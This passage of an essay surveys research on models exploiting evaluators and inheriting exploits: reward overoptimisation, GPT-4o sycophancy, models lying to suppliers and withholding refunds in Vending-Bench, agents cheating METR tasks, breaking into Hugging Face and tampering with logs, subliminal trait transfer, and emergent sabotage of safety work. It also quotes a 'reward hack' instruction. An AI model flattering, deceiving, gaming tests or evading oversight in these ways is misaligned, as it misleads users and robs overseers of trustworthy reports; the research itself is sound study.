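The decline was also uneven. Alignment for retail fell to 0.008 in the first five rounds and then partly recovered. For news, it was higher after 15 rounds than at the start, so an experiment that ended there would have shown a fall in only five of the six. The documents hardly became more alike, and the retail ones became slightly less alike, although the simulation's full name is Content Homogenization under Ranking Signal Exploitation.

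Gao and colleagues conclude that ranking success became a less reliable sign of quality, which goes slightly beyond what they measured. Alignment measures closeness to the winners on five features, not the ranking itself. The ranking model may respond to things that the 25 features don't capture, so its actual order could have been a better or worse guide to quality than this closeness was.

The simulation also limits the available exploits, because the rewriting model is told not to invent anything. Gao and colleagues checked 3,472 rewrites and found invented content in 3.4%, with no sign that rewrites got worse in later rounds. They take this as evidence that invented content didn't build up. However, they compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so they counted new inventions but not inherited ones. A document that never won would go through nearly six rewrites in 20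 rounds. If each rewrite has an independent 3.4% chance of adding invented content, about 18% of such documents would have acquired some by the end.

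## What do language models do when selected on approval, sales, profit or test scores?

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to a request, an evaluator scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high scorers more likely. The training program doesn't copy answers whole, as a program might copy a headline, but the effect is similar. Habits that earn high scores, such as opening with praise, become more common in the next version whether or not anyone wanted them.

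*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common kinds of evaluator, each of which leaves something out. A reward model reduces many people's opinions to one number. A language model acting as judge has blind spots that the model in training can learn to exploit. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests, checks only the result and not how the model got there, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning can score as well as a proof. Wang and colleagues think reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, because they get better at finding whatever the score misses. The survey sorts known cases in a useful way but doesn't test that claim.

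### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how far developers can push a model towards a score that predicts human approval before its answers get worse. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those judgements and served as proxies.

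As selection on a proxy got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. When the program simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The answer that scores highest on the proxy is then 0.83 better than a random one when chosen from 10 answers, 1.00 better when chosen from about 150, and 0.81 better when chosen from 10,000. The developer gets a slightly worse answer from 10,000 than from 10, but the chosen answer is still better than a random one until there are about 24 million to choose from.

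Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, the precaution that Kwa and colleagues analysed, worked no better than stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formula for reinforcement learning implies that retraining the proxy on fresh judgements during training would postpone the decline, but they didn't test this.

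Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when answers become absurdly long.

The experiment leaves out an important source of error because it defined true quality as the gold model's score. Real people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, so selecting on their approval can fail even if the reward model predicts that approval perfectly.

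Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that these methods over-optimise along the same curve, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Rafailov's team measured quality by how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model, preferred the new answers, so they also used a machine in place of people.

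Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the best achievable quality improves with more data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Quality rose very slowly. In their theory, the best achievable quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. Extreme values are as rare here as among the headlines, where the best of 10,000 was only two and a half times as useful as the best of 10.

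The measurements rule out growth even roughly proportional to the data, but they don't settle the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The safe amount of selection also depends on the data, which is the more practical result for a developer. In the theory, ten times as many comparisons make it safe to pick from at most about ten times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with real human preferences to future work.

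### Approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to that test when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version showed what researchers call *sycophancy*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

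OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave the model fresher data. Each change looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

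A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 6 points and a flattering answer 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 3 and 5. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 5.0 to 4.8. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

Users' approval then influenced the update a second time. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They gave these to small groups of users, who preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to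 it every day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and, according to the newspaper, found it too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise. The team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. By both accounts, the company went with its good numbers over the unease of a few experienced people. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the numbers couldn't have shown the problem.

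Complaints began almost at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. The public's mockery is a little puzzling, since test users had liked the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is plausible, since one compliment is pleasant and people may stop believing compliments only after hearing many. But the complaints came from the company's most vocal users, and the average user may never have minded.

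In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective part of a user decides whether to open the app again, so return visits come close to measuring what she really wants, and should do so better than a thumbs-up. Flattery makes return visits a less reliable measure because it also influences the reflective part. A person who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant may decide, on reflection, that the chatbot is useful, and come back the next day with another plan.

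The withdrawal only partly undid the change. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, which flattered people less. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

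The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters gathered these cases one by one, so they can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and they can't all be due to HH, which was the default for only a few days. They are still a reason to take the goal seriously, because a thumbs-up from somebody in crisis is weak evidence that the answer helped.

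### Sales, votes and likes

In the GPT-4o case, outsiders can't separate the effect of users' approval from everything else that OpenAI changed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment that could isolate the effect of approval. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts supplied.

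Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all 20 characters in the audience. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages. Every character read both, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou used this feedback in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trains on whichever of two messages most of the audience chose, and the program discards the other. In the *text feedback* method, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments, so it can learn what they liked about the chosen message. Each model trained on 1,024 items and then wrote messages for 1,024 new ones. A fourth model, GPT-4o, checked these messages for several kinds of bad behaviour.

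In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% rise in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains are percentage points above an even split. A 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's. The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and most start from low rates.

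| Share of messages flagged | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
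| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is the change from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama trained with text feedback, or about three more pitches in a thousand. Even that may be noise, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and in two of those checks flagged 2.54% both before and after training. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama trained with the other method, which raised deception by only 5.7%. The election figures also combine two models, since the gain in votes came from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen.

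In the engagement results, the number of posts with unsupported numbers rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024 for Qwen trained with text feedback, an increase too large to be explained by chance in the choice of articles. Llama's posts attracted more likes after training but contained fewer unsupported numbers.

"Disinformation" is a strong word here, because it covered any number that wasn't in the source. For example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. The check for deception in sales was broader and covered any pitch that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. One product description for a watch case didn't mention the material, but the trained model advertised soft, flexible silicone.

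El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second audience, described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Bad behaviour increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and check with the first audience, and in 13 with the second. Populist language rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. Encouragement of unsafe acts rose in all four comparisons with the first audience but fell in three of the four with the second.

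The repeat also shows roughly how much these rates vary without any audience influence. The untrained Llama used unsupported numbers in 7.78% of its posts in the first set of runs and 5.86% in the second. Llama's apparent improvement on social media, from 7.78% to 5.53%, is only slightly larger than that difference.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline. Selection for an audience's approval reliably made campaign statements more populist, and it made one of the two models put unsupported numbers in its posts much more often. Whether the shift towards populism is an exploit depends on the goal, since phrases like "fight for the people" aren't false and some of the candidates may talk that way. The evidence for deceptive selling is weak, apart from a rise from 2.44% to 3.58% in Llama with the second audience and text feedback.

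Automated judges add their own errors. When people labelled 100 of the messages, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 88. But half of those messages were examples of bad behaviour, while in the real output such messages were often only one in fifty. At that rate, if the judge wrongly flags one clean message in a hundred, about a third of the messages it flags will be clean, even if it catches every bad one. The check used only ten clean messages per category, which is too few to rule out that error rate.

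The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. One model plays all 20 characters, so their choices all reflect that model's preferences. The characters also saw only the two messages and couldn't punish a false claim, whereas a real customer can return a watch case that turns out to be plastic. This probably exaggerates the problem, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. The light training probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, because each model went through a single round and chose between two messages at a time, and an advertiser could apply more pressure than that.

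### Profit in a simulated shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine business in a test called Vending-Bench. In the current version, a model starts with $500 and spends a simulated year finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model, and described how. The model promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. It made false claims to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices, and when one asked for advice about suppliers, it recommended expensive ones.

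The Andon Labs experiment is nearly the opposite of El and Zou's. Andon Labs told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The balance was never used to update the model, which was the same at the end of the year as at the beginning. The test therefore shows a model following an instruction, perhaps too literally. El and Zou's models were instructed to be truthful, but drifted from that instruction because training rewarded whatever the audience chose.

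A tester could separate the two explanations by removing the instruction to do whatever it takes. If the model then pays its refunds, the instruction explains most of what happened. If it still keeps the money, earlier training has probably left it with a tendency to put results first. Some doubt would remain, because the model showed signs of having detected that the business was a simulation, and it may act differently in a simulation, as people do in a game.

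Using the balance to choose between models creates selection pressure. Suppose a firm tries ten models in its shop for a month and keeps the most profitable one. A model that quietly skips refunds has an advantage over an equally good one that pays them, so the firm will tend to pick it without having asked for dishonesty. A developer who trained a model on the balance would apply the same pressure far more often. Vending-Bench can't measure how strong that effect would be, but it shows that a capable model can already find the exploits.

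### Test scores

Developers also compete on public rankings, where they may select among versions of a model before anyone outside the company sees a result. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. In the 2025 paper "The Leaderboard Illusion", Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

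If all 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. A company that may submit only one version gets no such advantage. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the role of chance by submitting two identical copies of a model, which received different ratings.

Luck of this kind wears off if the chosen version keeps collecting votes after its release, but a tendency to give voters what they like does not. The version of Llama 4 that did so well on the site was one Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version the public could download ranked much lower. Voters who see two answers side by side may well prefer the longer and friendlier one, just as ChatGPT's test users preferred HH.

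When the score comes from tasks rather than votes, a capable model can sometimes get it without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day, then calculates its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or uses a loophole as a failure. This model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how those attempts were counted, as the results listed by R&D World show.

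| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (range of uncertainty 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Counting the attempts as failures underrates a model that could have done the work without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it may not be able to do. Leaving them out is a compromise, but it discards attempts at several of the longest tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a long horizon. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

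METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The true rate could be higher still, since METR may have missed some attempts. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which helps in spotting cheating, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

METR caught this because it examines what the model did as well as whether it passed. A developer who chose between training runs by the share of tests passed would be using the third row of the table. The apparent fivefold advantage that Oved and colleagues traced to exploits arose in the same way.

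A month later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills went much further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

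About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

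Spending several days this way is strange if the agents aim to show that they can hack. It makes more sense if training has rewarded them for passing tests, so that the scorer matters most to them. This explanation is an inference, because behaviour in one test can't reveal which part of training produced it.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues left adversarial failure out of their study because the models of the time couldn't manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that their curves might break down once models could. These curves describe a model that drifts into the evaluator's blind spots as selection gets stronger, and they don't account for agents that deliberately look for those blind spots.

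## How do exploits pass from one generation of AI models to the next?

A program copies a winning headline word for word, and a cow passes genes to her calf. Language models have no single equivalent, but developers build each new model partly from older ones. A habit that once earned a high score can therefore reach a later model through several channels:

- *Weights*, another word for a model's parameters. Developers often take an existing model and train it further. What it learned before stays unless the new training changes it.
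- *Outputs*. A new model can learn from text that an older one wrote. Developers call this *distillation* when a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher".
- *Grades*. An older model can score the new one's answers. This passes on whatever the older model rates highly, which may differ from what it writes itself.
- *Code, tests and training environments*, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. If an older model writes a test with a loophole, every model that trains on the test can find it.

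### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. OpenAI trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage the style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which has since been withdrawn. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

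During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting as in answers with it. OpenAI believes that answers with goblins were then used to train later models, and it found many in the training data for GPT-5.5. The company withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

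Without an experiment, we can't tell how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from reused answers and how much came from the faulty reward, which may still have been in use. Goblins are also unusually easy to trace because researchers can search for the word.

### Habits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, their term for the finding that a model's outputs can carry a habit that no reader would find in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than such numbers. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and the researcher asks for its favourite animal. In many cases the student is much more likely to say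 "cat" than before training.

Cloud's team found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model from Alibaba. A plausible reason is that the same weights affect both the animals a model names and the digits it picks. A student that starts from the teacher's weights and learns to match its digits will also move towards the teacher's preferred animal. In a model with different weights, the digits and the animals aren't linked in the same way.

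A model can also learn to cheat from lists of numbers written by another model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chess game that a model can win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They altered a teacher model's internal activity until it tried to hack in nearly every game, then trained three student models on 100,000 of its number lists. The students hacked in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers. However, these students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely options at each step, which carry much more information than the numbers alone.

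The same team also confirmed that transfer is limited when the teacher and student have different base models. They trained students on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base as the teacher improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from another company's model family stayed at about 9.5%, its accuracy without the teacher, although it reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly.

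Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can transfer from teacher to student without a shared base. They trained thousands of small students on lists written by teachers that each favoured an animal, and counted a transfer when a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students with a transfer | Median rise among those students |
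|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on, the method that takes less computing and is more common in these experiments. Tang and colleagues still found it in a small model after adjusting all the weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the effect but found none in one model, Ministral. For now, the risk looks greatest within one company's family of models, which often share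 a base model.

### Ten generations without selection

All these experiments stop after one step. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) called in August for tests over several rounds, and one appeared the following month. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen model to favour owls. Each copy then wrote lists of numbers, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. That model wrote the lists used to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

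The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The next generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. Two of the three starting models were chosen because most of their lists passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the habit faster.

A model could also have the habit without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the instruction that had preceded every training conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. Adding this difference to an untouched model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the instruction. A developer who tested only the models' behaviour, and only without the instruction, would have missed the habit.

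Nothing rewarded the owl habit in this experiment, so the experiment measures only the transmission term of the Price equation. Between the fifth and tenth generations, each round of copying lost about 7% of the habit. If a fifth of candidates have a habit and copying loses it at that rate, the equation implies that the habit will hold steady when those candidates leave about 10% more copies than the others.

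Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested chains of models with and without something like selection in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and ran some chains for 20 cycles. When each cycle started from the original model and trained it to imitate its predecessor's answers, the trait usually held steady or faded. When the models imitated documents instead, the trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs. The writing usually got worse as the trait grew, and one superstitious model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

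The result changed when each model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When the weights also carried over from cycle to cycle, superstition and a mystical, effusive tone grew steadily stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, this growth mostly stopped. Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newer answers. This is a simplification, but it is close to what happened when ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery.

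### When a cheat passes the test

A score can also preserve a cheat that is rare in an older model's outputs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or change either file so that a wrong answer passed.

Researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the attempts they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats. The filter kept every successful cheat because it checked only whether an attempt passed.

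Of eight models trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then trained some of the other six on o4-mini's filtered attempts before reinforcement learning. These models hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began, but two later cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts. Others cheated in fewer than 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero.

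The students may have inherited a particular way of cheating. One student that had seen o4-mini's attempts almost always rewrote the checking program, as o4-mini sometimes had, while another that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number. The two models also differed in size, so o4-mini's examples may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

### Older models as graders, and repeated feedback

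A model that grades another model's answers can pass on a fault it doesn't have itself. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), student models wrote their own answers and trained on a teacher model's scores. One teacher gave higher scores to short, correct answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. Another gave higher scores to overlong, repetitive answers, and its student learned to write those but not to reason like the teacher.

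Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements can help limit exploits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula implied that this would postpone the point where a higher score means worse answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea over four rounds. In each round, a gold model again stood in for people and judged the current language model's answers to 1,000 requests. A small reward model learned from those judgements, and the language model then trained on its scores.

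The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores shrank from round to round, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. The new judgements covered the answers that had exploited the previous reward model, so the next reward model learned to give them lower scores. Keeping the judgements from all earlier rounds worked best.

Restarting the language model from the same early version each round was the most reliable method. When its weights carried over, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with new reward models, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Like Gao's experiment, this one leaves out exploits that fool people, which fresh human judgements would reward again in every round.

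### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent can also pass habits to its later runs through its notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs three times and write down strategies it could reuse. When the agent was given these notes, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though its weights hadn't changed. Part of the drop may have come from giving the agent any long text about getting code written, regardless of what the notes said.

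In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote histories of past cases, including customers' reactions, and gave them to leading models. In one example, a service agent offers unrequested refunds because earlier refunds had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, several of the models chose actions that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business. Because the researchers designed the histories, that figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. But histories like these are plain text, so a company that upgraded its agent to a new model could pass them on unchanged.

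Models can also pass on faults through the tools and training tasks they create. Agents that built tools and later reused them introduced potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. In a separate experiment, models that trained by solving tasks they had set themselves became less safe as training went on.

### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". They let a model learn to cheat on coding tests like those the company used in real training. The model then misbehaved in ways no test had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work on AI safety.

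When developers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes an instruction of this type, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", and explains to the model that this will help find weak tests. This probably works because a model that has permission to cheat isn't also learning to defy its developers, as it would be if it cheated against instructions.

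*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misbehaviour increased when models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models with permission to cheat scored about as well as those that had never cheated. Training a model beforehand on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection, even though the model said it believed this when asked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until a cue triggers it, much as the owl effect depended on an instruction.

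Breeders would call the wider misbehaviour a correlated response, like the Holsteins' loss of fertility. It matters more over several generations of models than in a single model, because a model that sabotages safety work may also write the next model's training data or grade its answers. Fixing the coding test would remove the original reward for cheating but would not undo the wider misbehaviour.

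Permission to cheat could also get lost between generations. If a developer trained the next model on transcripts that contain the cheats but left out the instruction permitting them, that model would learn from cheating that seemed unauthorized. This follows from the explanation above, but it needs to be tested.

### How much of the loop runs by itself?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any error those models share with Claude could affect it.

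Code is a wider channel for exploits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's capacity to review code now limits how fast the company can work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* says Anthropic sees itself on a path where people still set the direction. This is not yet fully automated selection, but as reviewers fall behind, a loophole in a test that Claude wrote is more likely to reach the next model's training.

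### What breaks inheritance?

Training a new base model from random starting weights closes the first channel and, judging by the experiments with numbers, most of the hidden part of the second. It doesn't remove visible habits from the training text or fix loopholes in tests. Two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models found the cheat with no examples to copy, so a new model may rediscover a loophole that developers leave open.

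A filter removes only what it is designed to detect. Searching for creature words can remove mentions of goblins, but a filter that admitted only digits still let a teacher model pass on its preference for owls, and one that kept answers that passed also kept those that passed by cheating. Rewriting the data may work better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the hidden signal. That may not hold for every model, since small models kept 40% to 92% of the effect when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies.

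A new evaluator removes the advantage an exploit had under the old one, but the behavior can persist in weights and data until later training removes it. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by both replacing the evaluator and restarting the model, though a restart also discards useful things the model had learned.

Nobody seems to have published a long, controlled series in which developers score competing models and build each generation from the winner. Vo's ten generations had no selection, Roe's chains had no competing candidates, and Wolf's experiment stopped after four rounds. AI companies have longer series in their archives, but they usually change the weights, data, graders and tests at once from one model to the next.

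## Does it matter whether developers or the market do the selecting?

In the experiments on inheritance, researchers chose which model would teach the next one. Once models are on sale, many more people affect which ones have successors. Customers pay for some and drop others, hobbyists adapt the ones they can download, and companies imitate whatever sells. Some researchers fear that this competition will favour AI systems that deceive people and protect themselves, even if no developer wants such systems.

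### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels distinguish two kinds of selection. In *breeder selection*, people set the criteria and control copying. In *ecosystem selection*, an open environment determines what spreads, and people lose control of copying.

The news site's headline program acts as a breeder. Its owners chose to count clicks, and they can switch the program off. Chain letters that threaten bad luck to anyone who doesn't forward them are subject to ecosystem selection. Nobody scores them, and the ones that more people forward become more common.

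Developers who select among systems have a goal and a proxy for it, so a system can score well on the proxy without meeting the goal. Market selection has no goal because nobody runs it, and the only criterion is how well something spreads. A frightening chain letter, for example, spreads because frightened people forward it, without exploiting a flaw in anyone's measurement.

Müller and colleagues expect ecosystem selection to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Boudry, a Belgian philosopher and the main critic of the *PNAS* paper, agrees that this kind of selection is dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he describes one of their examples, a simulated world called Tierra in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead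 of carrying their own, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

Müller and colleagues don't consider breeding safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also make them better at deceiving people and escaping control, a side effect that breeders would call a correlated response to selection.

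### Hendrycks's four premises

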